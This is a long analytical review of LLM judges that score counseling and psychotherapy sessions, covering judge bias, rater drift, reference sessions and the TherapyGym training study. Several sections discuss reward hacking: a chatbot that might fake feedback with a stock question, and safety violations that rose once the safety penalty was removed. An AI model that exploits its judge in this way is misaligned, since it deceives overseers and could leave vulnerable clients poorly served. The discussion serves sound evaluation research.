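A judge that compares chatbots would be seriously flawed if it preferred familiar phrasing. Direct evidence from mental health is reassuring so far. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) had three judges from different companies rate replies to 250 therapy scenarios, for about 3,000 judgments. On average, judges scored models from their own family no differently from others. But two of the three were stricter with their own family's model, so the third was presumably more lenient, and the average can hide such a bias. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 gave its highest overall scores to sessions by a Claude counselor.

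Meng and colleagues argue that GPT-5-Nano doesn't favor its own dialogues because it scored them 0.24 points lower than GLM-5 did. But GPT-5-Nano may be stricter with good dialogues in general, since it also scored those of the other three leading models 0.23 to 0.57 points lower than GLM-5 did. GPT-5-Nano ranked its own dialogues first and those of a model called Phi second, while GLM-5 ranked Phi's first and GPT-5-Nano's second. That hints at a slight bias toward its own dialogues, though the difference is small and could have other causes. Badawi and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding each judge's ratings of its own replies.

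### When one good impression spreads to every item

LLM judges may be prone to the halo effect too. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) reports strong correlations between empathy and fidelity to ACT in simulated sessions, but acknowledges that they may be inflated because the same LLM judge rated both. Following ACT often involves responding empathically, so a correlation alone can't prove a halo effect. Researchers could check whether the judge's scores on two items correlate more strongly than experts' scores on the same items.

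In *Rolling With Resistance*, one automated judge rated counselors' replies on two aspects of motivational interviewing: how well they kept to the goal of the conversation and how well they attended to the client. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.07, so they did not reflect a single general impression. However, the judge's agreement with the majority view of three human coders was modest, with weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.54.

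### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript usually omits tone of voice, the length of pauses and the timing of interruptions. When the client says she snaps at her kids, a counselor might wait five seconds for her to go on or might interrupt her with a reply. The two responses can look the same in the transcript, but a rater listening to the recording might give them very different Partnership scores.

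These omissions can't explain the leniency in Kiuchi and colleagues' or Kamber and colleagues' studies, because the experts read text too. They matter more when experts rate recordings but the judge reads only transcripts. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* estimates their effect using 195 recorded conversations in which medical and teaching students practiced counseling. Four LLM judges, running on three small models, scored the transcripts, and a statistical model used their scores to predict an expert's overall rating. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.523 with the expert's ratings. Adding measurements of pitch, loudness, gaze, smiling and facial expression raised it to only 0.533, a change that could easily be due to chance.

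Most of what software could predict about the experts' overall impressions was therefore in the words. But the added measurements were averages over a whole session, which would barely reflect one sarcastic remark or well-timed silence. The software also predicted a general impression, so the study doesn't show that text is enough to rate an item that depends on tone. Knowing who said what helped prediction more than knowing how they sounded. In one group of sessions, both speakers were on a single audio track, and correcting the speaker labels raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.10.

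The wording of the rubric also affected agreement with experts. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.42 when it rated qualities taken from the experts' own rating instruments, such as specific empathic techniques, and at 0.32 when it rated generic qualities such as clarity and engagement.

Giving a judge the audio doesn't necessarily help. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests general spoken conversation, found that LLM judges agreed with people more closely when they read transcripts with notes on tone and background sound than when they heard the recordings. With raw audio, correlations on non-verbal qualities fell as low as 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), a judge with only a transcript matched or beat an audio judge on two sets of spoken answers. Neither study involved counseling, and newer models may make better use of sound. For now, adding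 notes on pauses and tone to the transcript may be more practical.

### Human raters have some of these faults too

People also respond to surface features. Kamber and colleagues' experts preferred the longer replies by a wide margin, just as the judge did. In a part of Jha and colleagues' study that used 34 real MI transcripts, human raters scored Gemini 2.5 Pro highest 26 times and the addiction psychiatrist who had led the sessions highest seven times. The psychiatrist's median utterance was seven words long and Gemini's was 27. Length can't be the whole reason, because the other two models wrote even longer utterances, of about 45 words, and seldom came first. In general chatbot comparisons, Chen and colleagues found that a program using only the surface form of two answers predicted 67% of people's votes, when guessing would get 50%.

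Human raters show halo effects too. Gutermann and colleagues doubted whether even trained raters could keep their liking for a therapist out of their scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM judges that grade essays, found no convincing evidence that these judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. It did find that they differed widely in severity, as untrained people do.

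So it would be unfair to reject an automated judge for faults that clinics already accept in human raters. But averaging corrects leniency less well when every judge shares it. Some human raters are strict and others generous, so averaging a panel's scores removes part of the difference. All seven judges in the two versions of Kiuchi and colleagues' paper were lenient on overall quality, by more than a point on average, and averaging their scores would not remove that excess.

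## Do raters' standards drift, and does automation prevent it?

A clinic that only wants to know whether its counselors are improving could live with a lenient judge, provided the judge was equally lenient all year. *Rater drift* is a change over time in how a rater applies an unchanged rubric. *Therapist drift* is a change in the counseling itself. In CBT, according to the Beck Institute's *Conceptualizing and Reducing Therapist Drift*, it means that clinicians move away from the treatment as it was designed, often without realizing it. If the clients stay much the same, the two add up:

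change in average score = change in the counseling + change in the rating

The average score alone can't show whether the counseling or the raters' standards changed. *The trajectory of fidelity in a multiyear trial of the Family Check-Up* followed 79 families for four years in a program that combines MI with parent training. Sigmarsdóttir, Domenech Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) report in *Five-year fidelity assessment of an evidence-based parenting program (GenerationPMTO)* that fidelity scores in that trial fell slightly and that the decline was associated with less improvement in the children's behavior. This association suggests that at least some of the change was in the counseling, because raters who had merely become stricter with everyone would not have produced it.

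### What happens when the checking stops

Psychologists began testing observers for drift around 1970. For *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) paid 18 undergraduates to code a film of mothers and their children for five minutes a day. Two experimenters had already agreed on the correct codes. Each observer's training ended once they had matched at least 70% of those codes on two consecutive days.

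Average agreement with the correct codes was 81% on the last day of training and 65% on the next day, and then stayed between 57% and 71%. Taplin and Reid had told a third of the observers that nobody would check their work after training, a third that someone would later check a random 20% of it, and a third that someone would check it on announced days. Agreement dropped in all three groups. The differences between the groups were not significant, but six people per group is too few to rule out a difference. The group told about announced checks did better on those days than on the days before and after.

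The drop may have had causes besides carelessness. During training, an experimenter coached observers through the day's film twice before the scored attempts, and this coaching stopped when training ended. The observers also saw the film in the order it was shot, so the later parts may have been harder. Agreement was lower when more kinds of behavior were on screen (r = −0.52).

Still, the announced days suggest that being checked matters in itself. Two small pilot studies in Reid and DeMaster's *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* (1972) suggest the same. In the first, two students agreed on 82% of codes at the end of training. Reid and DeMaster then told them that they would be watching different children and that nobody could check their accuracy. The students were still watching the same child for part of each session, and their agreement fell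 to 27% the next day. In the second study, two other pairs agreed on 76% and 72% of codes on announced check days and on 57% to 66% on most other days. These four students happened to attend a psychology lecture about a similar earlier experiment. Their agreement that day was close to the training standard, but it fell again the next day.

In the earlier experiment, Reid's *Reliability assessment of observation data* (1970), accuracy dropped by 25 percentage points. The observers used a complicated code and typically had only six hours of training, but inexperience doesn't fully explain the drop either. Taplin and Reid report that *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, by Romanczyk and colleagues, found an even larger drop among observers with a simpler code and at least three months of training and experience.

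These observers all coded behavior moment by moment, which resembles the MITI's counts more than its global scores. The drop was also sudden, so "drift" is slightly misleading. But the experiments cast doubt on the common practice in fidelity research of measuring agreement early and assuming it lasts. Schoppee, Scarton and colleagues (2022), in *Dignity therapy intervention fidelity*, report kappas of 0.75 to 1.0 for a checklist used with a short therapy for seriously ill people. The second rater scored the first 12 transcripts available out of 46, so the kappas are weak evidence of how the main rater scored the other 34.

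### How two raters can agree while both move away from the manual

Hidden checks can catch raters who become careless, because careless raters disagree with each other. They may miss raters whose standards move together.

Suppose two MITI coders train together and code 100 reflections by one counselor. Thirty are clearly complex, 50 are clearly simple, and 20 are doubtful. The manual tells coders to record doubtful reflections as simple, so both report that 30% are complex, which is below the 40% threshold for fair practice. Over the next few months, the two discuss many hard cases and get used to hearing added meaning in them. When they code the same recordings again, both record the 20 doubtful reflections as complex. The counselor's share of complex reflections is now 50%, which meets the threshold for good practice. The coders' kappa was 1.0 both times because they agreed on every reflection.

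*The effects of feedback on observer reliability* reports a similar split between agreement and accuracy in an experiment with pairs of observers. Pairs who learned both how well they agreed with each other and how well they matched a set of correct codes improved on both measures. Pairs who learned only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more but matched the correct codes less. Pairs with no feedback got worse on both. Observers also agreed more with their partners than with members of other pairs, much as the in-house raters in the depression trial agreed with each other but not with the outside expert.

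A team that meets to resolve its disagreements without an outside standard is in roughly the same position as the second group. If its kappa rises, the raters may be learning the manual or picking up each other's habits.

### Scoring the same recordings years apart

Researchers can measure drift directly by having people score the same recording at different times, since the recorded performance doesn't change. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* did this in clinical skills exams by embedding filmed performances among the others. Examiners scored the films 6.2% lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early. The exam scores as a whole showed no significant trend, so they would not have revealed the change.

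Over longer periods, well-trained raters can be very stable. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* retested practitioners who used a scale of children's everyday functioning. The average correlation between their total scores and the reference scores was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. These figures are weaker evidence of stability than they look, because the correlation would not change if every rater became a point more generous. The three-year figure also covers only 193 of the original 315 practitioners, and people taking a recertification test presumably know that someone will check their answers.

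In *Stability Amidst Change in the Measurement of Implementation Fidelity Over Time*, Basha, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared scores from 2004 and 2021 for the same 34 video segments from a parenting program. The group of coders was partly different in 2021. Coders rated five aspects of the therapist's work, such as teaching and session structure, from 1 to 9. Differences between therapists accounted for 38.1% of the variance in scores, differences between coders for 14.1% and differences between sessions for 10.7%. The year of coding did not contribute significantly, and the ICCs between the 2004 and 2021 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

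This is good evidence that a standard can last 17 years, even though the developers revised the manual twice, but the conditions were favorable. The three coders in 2004 had designed the rating system, and one of them scored every segment on both occasions. The later coders were system developers or certified specialists with long training. The 34 segments also came from only 16 families and four therapists, so a small shift could have gone undetected.

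### How rating teams try to prevent drift

Sigmarsdóttir and colleagues describe the same parenting program's unusually thorough routine for keeping its coders consistent. A central team of the same five people has met since 2010, usually every month. Before each meeting, they score a clip separately and write down how the manual supports each score. They then discuss the differences and agree on a final score. Coders at seven sites in six countries take a yearly test against these agreed scores, and their agreement stayed good to excellent over the five years studied.

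Such a system is vulnerable because the central team sets the standard. If its five members all gradually began scoring more generously, the sites would follow and everyone would keep passing the yearly test. Only a comparison with old scores, like the one from 2004, can detect this drift.

Therapy trials usually use a simpler method. In *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder* (Connolly Gibbons, Mack and colleagues, 2014), the adherence and competence raters recalibrated monthly. Gutermann and colleagues had their two raters compare scores on every fifth video and discuss the differences, but did not let them change the scores afterward. Revising the scores after discussion would have made the raters' agreement look better than it was.

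Recalibration seems to improve agreement between raters beyond what basic training achieves. *Training Effects with the Observer-Rated Cognitive Errors and the Coping Action Patterns* followed raters through six months of training on two psychotherapy scales and found that agreement rose during the basic phase and rose again, by a smaller amount, during the later calibration phase.

Another common safeguard is to keep double coding a share of the sessions. In *Measuring fidelity of delivery of the Community Occupational Therapy in Dementia-UK intervention*, Walton, Tombor and colleagues (2019) had coders practice until their kappa was above 0.61 on several sets of transcripts, then double coded 10% of sets to check that agreement held. This would show if coders began to disagree with each other, but not if their standards shifted together. To detect a shared shift, a team can mix unmarked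 old recordings that the raters no longer remember in with the new ones, and compare the new scores with the originals.

A team can also reduce the harm from drift by having raters score sessions in random order. Suppose raters become half a point more generous during a project. If they score all the first-year sessions before the second-year ones, the counselors will appear to have improved. Mixing the two years together spreads the extra generosity about equally across both, so it still adds noise but no longer looks like a trend. This works in a trial where scoring can wait until the end. A clinic that gives weekly feedback has to score sessions as they arrive, so it depends more on *reference sessions*, a fixed set of recordings with settled scores that raters score again at intervals.

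### What stays fixed in an automated judge

A trained classifier gives a transcript the same score in March and November unless someone alters it. Its scores aren't affected by fatigue, a colleague's habits or the end of regular checks. An LLM judge can be nearly as steady if the clinic keeps the same model, prompt and settings. This is easiest with an open-weight model on the clinic's own computers, which is how Pillai and colleagues ran their judges. If the clinic uses a hosted model over the internet, the company that runs it can replace or withdraw it.

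Even an unchanged LLM judge may not give exactly the same rating twice, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Developers can turn off most of this randomness, although hosted models may still vary slightly from run to run. When Pillai and colleagues and Naher and colleagues repeated their runs, the results changed little, which suggests that this is a minor problem.

However, repeatable ratings can still be inaccurate. Naher and colleagues' models gave almost the same ratings each time but often disagreed with the human ratings. A judge can also be repeatable because it barely distinguishes between sessions, like the one in Kiuchi and colleagues' study that gave almost every session a 5.

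### Edited prompts and new models

People can change an automated judge's standard much faster than a team of raters is likely to change its own. For example, a developer who shortens the prompt might delete the rule that doubtful reflections count as simple. The counselor with 20 doubtful reflections could then go from 30% complex reflections to 50% immediately.

Real judges are sensitive to prompt wording too. Asking for evidence before the score made one of Pillai and colleagues' models less lenient, and in the study of three German collections, a more specific rubric improved a judge's agreement with experts. Those researchers changed the wording deliberately and measured the result, but a clinic's staff might edit a prompt to fix a formatting problem and not think to check the scores.

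Replacing the model can have a similar effect, and Kiuchi and colleagues' two sets of judges give an idea of its size, since both scored the same 18 simulated sessions. On Softening Sustain Talk, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.74 points higher than the experts. All four newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, were at most 1.50 points higher. A team that moved from the older Claude model to the newer one would therefore have seen scores fall by at least 0.24 points, on a five-point scale, for exactly the same transcripts. On Cultivating Change Talk, where both models were within 0.1 points of the experts, scores would have moved by less than 0.2. (Any changes that the researchers made to the prompt between the two versions of the paper would be part of these differences.)

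In this case the newer judge's ratings were closer to the experts' ratings, so the switch would have been an improvement. But on a chart of monthly averages, the counselors would have seemed to get worse at softening sustain talk.

### Twenty reference sessions

A clinic could catch such a change by rescoring old recordings. In an invented example, a clinic uses a judge that scores sessions from 1 to 5. The clinic holds an MI workshop at the end of June, and at the same time the company behind the judge replaces the model. The average score rises from 3.1 in June to 3.5 in July, and the director credits the workshop. But the clinic has kept 20 old recordings as reference sessions, and someone runs them through the new model.

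| Sessions | Average from the old model | Average from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| June | 3.1 | |
| July | | 3.5 |
| 20 reference sessions | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The new model scores the reference sessions 0.4 points higher, and nobody's counseling on those recordings has changed. The estimated improvement in the counseling is therefore:

(3.5 − 3.1) − (3.4 − 3.0) = 0

If nobody had rescored the 20 sessions, the clinic would probably have concluded that the workshop worked. A shift of 0.4 points per item on the CTRS would also raise a therapist's total score from 36 to just above the pass mark of 40.

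The 0.4 is only an estimate. If D is the standard deviation of the change in score across n reference sessions, the 95% margin of error for 20 sessions is:

margin = 2.09 × D/√n

With D at 0.6, the margin is 0.28, so the new model probably scores sessions between 0.12 and 0.68 points higher than the old one. That is enough to establish that the standard changed, but not to rule out a modest effect of the workshop in either direction. The estimate is this precise because both models scored the same sessions. If the clinic instead compared 20 sessions from June with 20 different ones from July, and scores varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 1, the margin would be about 0.64, and a shift of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

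The reference sessions should include weak, average and strong counseling, because a new model may score only the weak sessions higher than the old model did. Experts should also score these sessions, so that the clinic can tell whether the new model's scores are closer to the experts' scores than the old model's were, or further away.

Automation has its clearest advantage in rescoring. Creed and colleagues estimate that each rating costs $100 to $125, so having a person rescore 20 sessions would cost $2,000 to $2,500. Software can rescore them after every change to the prompt or the model. If the clinic has kept its transcripts and clients' consent allows it, the new model can also rescore every session from earlier years so that the whole record is scored by one standard, which few human teams could afford to do.

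### When the judge stays the same but the sessions change

Reference sessions reveal a change in the judge but, because they are old, not a change in the sessions it has to score. A clinic that starts to see teenagers, or moves from office visits to text chats, may bring in vocabulary that is new to its judge. The judge would still score the 20 old recordings exactly as before while making new errors on this month's sessions.

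A new transcription program could also change the scores. If the old program garbled some of the required steps, as may have happened in the Kenyan study, a better one would raise the scores even if the counselors and the judge stayed the same. To detect this, the clinic has to keep the audio of its reference sessions and transcribe it again with the new program, since rescoring the old transcripts would show no difference.

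When the clients or the type of session changes, the remedy is to have experts rate a fresh sample. But the experts' standards may have drifted too. If they have become half a point more generous since they scored the first sample, an automated judge that has not changed will appear to have become half a point stricter. The clinic could check for this by mixing some of the old recordings into the new sample without labeling them.

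## What happens when a judge's score becomes a training target?

A judge can become less accurate even if its standard stays the same, because those it scores may learn what raises their scores. On the CTRS, for example, therapists earn credit for checking how the client is responding to the session. Ordinary therapists who ask "How does that sound to you?" probably tend to change course when the answer is "not great", so a judge that relies mostly on such questions will agree with experts fairly well. But a chatbot trained to raise that judge's scores could learn to end every message with the question and ignore the answer. The judge would then badly overrate the chatbot, even though it still rated ordinary therapists as accurately as before. AI researchers call this reward hacking, or exploiting the judge.

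Scores lose some of their meaning even if nobody learns anything. The sessions with the highest scores include some that were good and some that the judge overrated. If the judge's and the experts' scores have the same spread and follow a straight line, then:

expected rise in experts' scores = correlation × rise in judge's scores

If the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.56 with the experts' ratings, sessions that the judge rates one point higher will average only 0.56 points higher in the experts' ratings. Training on the judge's score can raise the experts' ratings by even less, because it produces new kinds of session for which that correlation may not hold.

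### A chatbot trained on CTRS scores

*TherapyGym* compared a judge with experts, trained a chatbot on the judge's scores, and then had experts rate the trained chatbot.

The benchmark for the judge has 116 simulated conversations and 993 expert ratings. Seven language models played the therapist, and one of them, o3-mini, also played the patients, using CBT case descriptions. Each conversation has ten turns, five per speaker, which the researchers compare to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. Two CBT practitioners scored the 11 CTRS skills and marked four kinds of safety violation, such as failing to address a crisis.

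Both practitioners rated 23 of the conversations. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) ranged from 0.23 for guided discovery to 0.72 for pacing. The researchers left guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques (0.35) out of the training target. If experts can't agree on a skill, nobody can check whether the judge scores it correctly, and the chatbot may learn whatever the judge rewards instead of the skill. But 23 conversations are too few to decide reliably which skills to leave out. Interpersonal effectiveness was kept with an alpha of 0.37, and the 95% interval for guided discovery runs from about −0.22 to 0.68.

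The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best when given a rubric and examples of each skill. Its rank correlation with the experts then averaged 0.56 over the nine remaining skills, nearly as high as the experts' average correlation with each other, 0.61.

The researchers turned the judge's ratings into a reward for each conversation:

reward = Σ wᵢ × (scoreᵢ / 6) − Σ λⱼ × violationⱼ

The first sum covers the nine skills, each with a weight w of 1. The second covers the four kinds of safety violation, each counted as 1 if the judge finds it and 0 if not, with a penalty λ of 0.1.

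As written, the formula adds the nine skill scores, so one extra point on one skill raises the reward by 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for ignoring a crisis. The researchers probably averaged the scores instead. They report that a penalty of 0.2 often made the reward negative early in training. The untrained chatbot averaged 0.16 across the skills and committed about 1.5 violations per conversation, so at that penalty its reward would be 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14 with an average, but well above zero with a sum. With an average, the formula's penalty of 0.1 lowers the reward as much as losing 5.4 points on one skill.

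The chatbot was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. It had four conversations with each simulated patient, and training made its replies more likely if their conversation scored above the average of the four and less likely if it scored below. The judge scored 17,920 conversations for about $576. Human ratings would have cost about $2 million at the price per rating that Creed and colleagues give, though that price is for a much longer session.

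### Did the experts see the same improvement?

The two practitioners rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The judge scored the same conversations. The table shows the averages divided by 6, so 1 is the top score.

| Skill | Judge, before and after | Experts, before and after | Judge's rise minus experts' rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.03, 0.65 | 0.16, 0.60 | +0.18 |
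| Collaboration | 0.15, 0.68 | 0.15, 0.55 | +0.13 |
| Pacing | 0.10, 0.61 | 0.17, 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Focus on key thoughts | 0.10, 0.70 | 0.13, 0.67 | +0.06 |
| Strategy | 0.03, 0.57 | 0.09, 0.59 | +0.04 |
| Agenda | 0.00, 0.42 | 0.04, 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Understanding | 0.43, 0.77 | 0.26, 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.58, 0.78 | 0.38, 0.67 | −0.09 |
| Homework | 0.00, 0.17 | 0.01, 0.36 | −0.18 |
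| Average | 0.16, 0.59 | 0.15, 0.57 | +0.01 |

After training, the judge's scores for the chatbot were 0.43 higher and the experts' were 0.42 higher. If training had mainly exploited the judge, its scores would have risen much more than the experts' scores. Selecting ordinary sessions that the judge scored 0.43 higher on average would have raised the experts' scores by only about 0.24, so the chatbot must have learned a good deal that the experts also valued. The experts' final scores for the chatbot averaged about 3.4 out of 6 per skill, just below the 3.6 a therapist needs to reach the CTRS pass mark.

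The judge's and experts' scores agree less closely on individual skills. The judge's scores rose most on feedback, focus, strategy, collaboration and pacing, and they rose more than the experts' scores on all five. Mild exploitation of the judge would produce this pattern, but so would chance, since each of the experts' averages has a margin of error of up to 0.08. The gap is largest for feedback, which a chatbot could fake by asking a stock question.

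The gap for homework is equally large but in the other direction. The experts gave the trained chatbot twice the judge's homework score, though both rated homework as its weakest skill. If a judge gives too little credit for homework, training barely rewards the chatbot for assigning it, so a strict judge can distort training as well as a lenient one.

The safety results are more worrying, because missing a crisis is among the most serious errors a judge can make. On the benchmark, the judge was overcautious and flagged 129 violations where the experts marked 71. On the trained chatbot's conversations, it flagged fewer than the experts did, about 10 compared with 16 (average rates of 0.13 and 0.20). Before training, both rates were 0.38. The chatbot may have learned to respond to a crisis in a way that an expert would flag but the judge doesn't, though the numbers are small enough for chance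 to explain the difference.

### How hard did the training push?

The experts' ratings are the best evidence against large-scale exploitation, but both experts were coauthors of the paper. Although they didn't know which conversations came from the trained chatbot, they could probably guess, because it set agendas and the untrained one almost never did. The researchers therefore asked an outside clinician to rate ten conversations of each kind. The clinician's averages rose even more, from 0.19 before training to 0.69 after. If the published standard deviations are right, the totals for the untrained chatbot varied by less than one point out of 54, so the clinician apparently reacted to two recognizable styles more than to individual conversations.

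The chatbot could also improve a lot without exploiting the judge. The untrained version was told only to act as a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise. When the researchers used the judge's scores to improve these instructions, without training the model, the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 for the trained model. Much of the gain therefore came from steps that the original instructions didn't mention. A model is more likely to exploit a judge once the easy improvements have run out, and a small model trained for less than four and a half hours may not have reached that point.

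The researchers tested a crude exploit by rewriting a few therapist replies in each of 320 conversations to include more CBT vocabulary, which raised the average number of such terms from 1.9 to 6.4. The judge's average score stayed at 0.23. Making replies longer didn't change the score either. This suggests that keyword stuffing doesn't fool the judge, but training could still produce replies that raise the score in ways nobody has thought to test.

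Other models also scored the trained chatbot higher than the untrained one. On the same conversations, the difference was 0.48 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.33 for o3-mini and 0.40 for Claude. This makes it less likely that the improvement reflects a quirk of Claude's scoring, but all three models could share the same error.

With two new patient simulators, the judge's scores also rose on the two skills left out of the reward. Guided discovery rose more than any rewarded skill, from 0.09 to 0.71 with one simulator and from 0.04 to 0.73 with the other. *TherapyGym* treats this as evidence that the chatbot learned CBT more broadly. The rise could also be a halo effect, in which the judge scored these skills higher because everything else in the conversations looked like CBT. No expert ratings of the trained chatbot on these two skills are available, and the experts had agreed poorly on those skills in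 earlier ratings.

Another comparison raises doubts about what a high score means in such short conversations. A copy of the chatbot trained to imitate human CBT therapists' replies scored 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the untrained version. The imitation may have worked badly, but the low score may also reflect how the scale treats short conversations. Real therapists have most of an hour to set an agenda, examine a thought and assign homework, while the scale rewards a chatbot for doing all of this in five replies. A real client might find that exhausting, but the simulated patients couldn't quit, and nobody measured whether they would have.

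A chatbot can exploit the scale itself by doing well on its items and neglecting everything else. Expert CTRS ratings can't detect this, because the experts apply the same scale as the judge. The researchers saw signs of such exploitation when they removed the safety penalty. The judge's average skill rating still rose to 0.53, but the rate of safety violations rose to 0.43, worse than before any training.

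### Therapists who see their own scores

People can also learn to get high scores from an automated judge. In Project AFFECT, a trial that Creed and colleagues planned in Philadelphia, therapists and supervisors at five clinics receive CTRS scores from Lyssn's software. Every clinic starts with its usual services, and every two months the researchers randomly pick one to start using the feedback. The software scores recorded sessions throughout the trial, but staff see the scores only after their clinic has switched.

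The trial uses the software's scores both as feedback to therapists and as one of its main outcomes, which makes the test partly circular. Suppose a therapist's average score for setting an agenda rises from 2.5 to 4 once the feedback starts. The therapist may be setting better agendas, or may have noticed that the software gives credit for announcing one. Either way, the higher score would count as improved CBT skill.

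The software's earlier record can't rule this out. Creed and colleagues required its scores to reach 80% of human reliability, and they report that every CTRS item except understanding did. But the test sessions came from past training programs, whose therapists had never seen the software's scores. Lyssn, whose staff are among the paper's authors, also has human coders who keep checking the software. Coders who didn't know the phase could show whether the rise was real by rating sessions from before and after each clinic switched, but the protocol lists only the AI-generated scores as its measure of fidelity.

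Clients' symptoms can help show whether the feedback works without relying on CTRS scores. Before each session, clients fill in two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, and therapists report each month on who has dropped out. The software has no influence on how these measures are scored. If clients improve more once their clinic has the feedback, the feedback probably helped them. But the improvement could have other causes. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT (AFFECT)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, everyone knows which phase they are in, and the feedback phase also adds transcripts and annotation tools.

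A rise in CTRS scores without any change in symptoms would be harder to interpret. The therapists might have learned only how to get higher scores from the software, or they might have become more skillful without much effect on symptoms, since even human ratings of competence predict outcomes only weakly.

Creed and colleagues also plan a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of any benefit to clients came through better CBT. It multiplies the effect of feedback on CTRS scores by the link between CTRS scores and symptoms. Suppose feedback raises CTRS totals by five points, only one of which reflects better therapy, and each point normally goes with a depression score 0.1 points lower. The estimated reduction in depression from better CBT would be 0.5 points, when the true figure is 0.1. The 0.4-point difference would appear as harm that the feedback did in some other way. That result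 would be a sign that therapists had learned to raise their scores without a matching improvement in their therapy.

DecenTrialz's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*, a later copy of the registry record, lists the trial as completed on January 31, 2026, with 449 participants. The researchers do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. In the protocol, they had expected at least 1,875 clients, enough to detect a symptom difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Even if all 449 participants were clients, the smallest detectable difference would be roughly twice as large, according to a crude calculation that ignores how clients are grouped under therapists. A null result on symptoms would then be weak evidence that the feedback doesn't work.

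### Choosing a system by its CTRS score

A developer can also train on a judge indirectly, by keeping whichever version of a system scores best. Several research groups in 2026 used LLM-scored CTRS items to develop or evaluate synthetic CBT conversations, many of which serve as training data for chatbots. Most groups scored the same six items: understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, guided discovery, focus and strategy. These six items omit agenda, feedback and homework, the closest the CTRS comes to a list of required steps.

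The average score depends heavily on which items are included. When GPT-4o scored all 11 items for Gou, the usual six averaged 5.60 out of 6, so the other five averaged about 4.06. Gou notes that scores on the six are too close to the maximum to separate sessions well, and reports agenda, feedback and homework separately.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CCD-CBT*, give an example of how the six CTRS items can miss a lack of homework. They used a language model to check a rival dataset for homework, and it found none in 67.5% of the sessions. Yet when another model scored the six items, the rival dataset averaged 4.87 and their own, which includes homework planning, averaged 4.97. They also compared two judges on three chatbots. Both judges ranked the team's own chatbot first, but they disagreed on the order of the other two.

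Selecting by score can also favor easy clients. Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) built ODRA, a system whose simulated patients resist therapy to varying degrees. When they turned the resistance off, its CTRS scores rose from 4.23 to 5.32 for guided discovery and from 4.09 to 5.36 for strategy. The version with resistance also scored lower than two rival systems on both skills, although psychologists preferred ODRA's sessions on nearly every measure. A developer who looked only at CTRS scores would have dropped the resistance, which was meant to make the patients realistic.

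Some projects use the judge at several stages. In *DMT-CBT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini both to remove conversations with low CTRS scores from their training data and to score the chatbot they trained on the rest. They acknowledge that this may introduce "evaluation circularity". The filter removed only about 4% of conversations, so it optimized for the judge's score far less than *TherapyGym*'s training did. But a language model also estimated the clients' improvement in mood, based on simulated conversations, so this measure isn't an independent check like the questionnaires in Project AFFECT.

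*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) used the judge's scores only to choose among 15 ways of generating conversations. *PSY-STEP* (2026) measured counselor competence with GPT-4o's CTRS scores and added its own item on whether the counselor covered the client's automatic thoughts.

All six projects involved people in some form of checking, as the table shows.

| Project | Use of the LLM's CTRS scores | What the human raters or experts did |
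|---|---|---|
| Gou | Describing the finished conversations | Two raters scored general qualities and the working alliance |
| Liu and colleagues, *CCD-CBT* | Filtering training data and comparing chatbots | Two CBT practitioners chose between pairs of conversations on four qualities, such as empathy |
| Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues | Comparing systems | Licensed psychologists compared sessions on 13 measures and preferred ODRA's on 12 |
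| Liu and colleagues, *DMT-CBT* | Filtering training data and comparing chatbots | Two experts checked 100 conversations against the filter's criteria (kappa 0.46) and chose between pairs (kappa 0.51) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Choosing how to generate conversations | Four clinicians ranked conversations on five qualities (alpha 0.70) |
| *PSY-STEP* | Measuring counselor competence | Experts gave interviews |

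Most of these checks can show whether experts prefer a system's conversations to a rival's, but not whether the judge's CTRS scores match those that experts would give. *TherapyGym* tested that match by having experts score the same conversations on the same items. Mandal and colleagues instead rely on earlier studies that found close agreement between LLM judges and experts. But those studies used conversations from older systems, and the agreement may not hold for newer systems that developers selected for their high scores.

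## How accurate must a judge be for each use, and how can it be checked?

How accurate an automated judge needs to be depends on the consequences of its errors. Wrongly scoring a good session as poor wastes an hour of a supervisor's time in one program but denies a competent trainee certification in another. The table compares five uses. "Equal leniency" means the judge scores every session too high by the same amount.

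| Use | Costliest error | Does equal leniency matter? | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sessions for expert review | Nobody looks at a harmful session | No, if experts review a fixed number of the lowest scores | Share of poor sessions that the judge flags |
| Private feedback to a counselor | The counselor practices the wrong thing | Somewhat, because weak skills look fine | Agreement on each item |
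| Average scores in a trial | A wrong conclusion about a treatment | Only against a fixed standard | Leniency toward each treatment |
| Comparison of chatbots | A developer releases the worse system | No | Leniency toward each chatbot's style |
| Certification of an individual | A wrong pass or a wrong failure | Yes | Errors near the pass mark |

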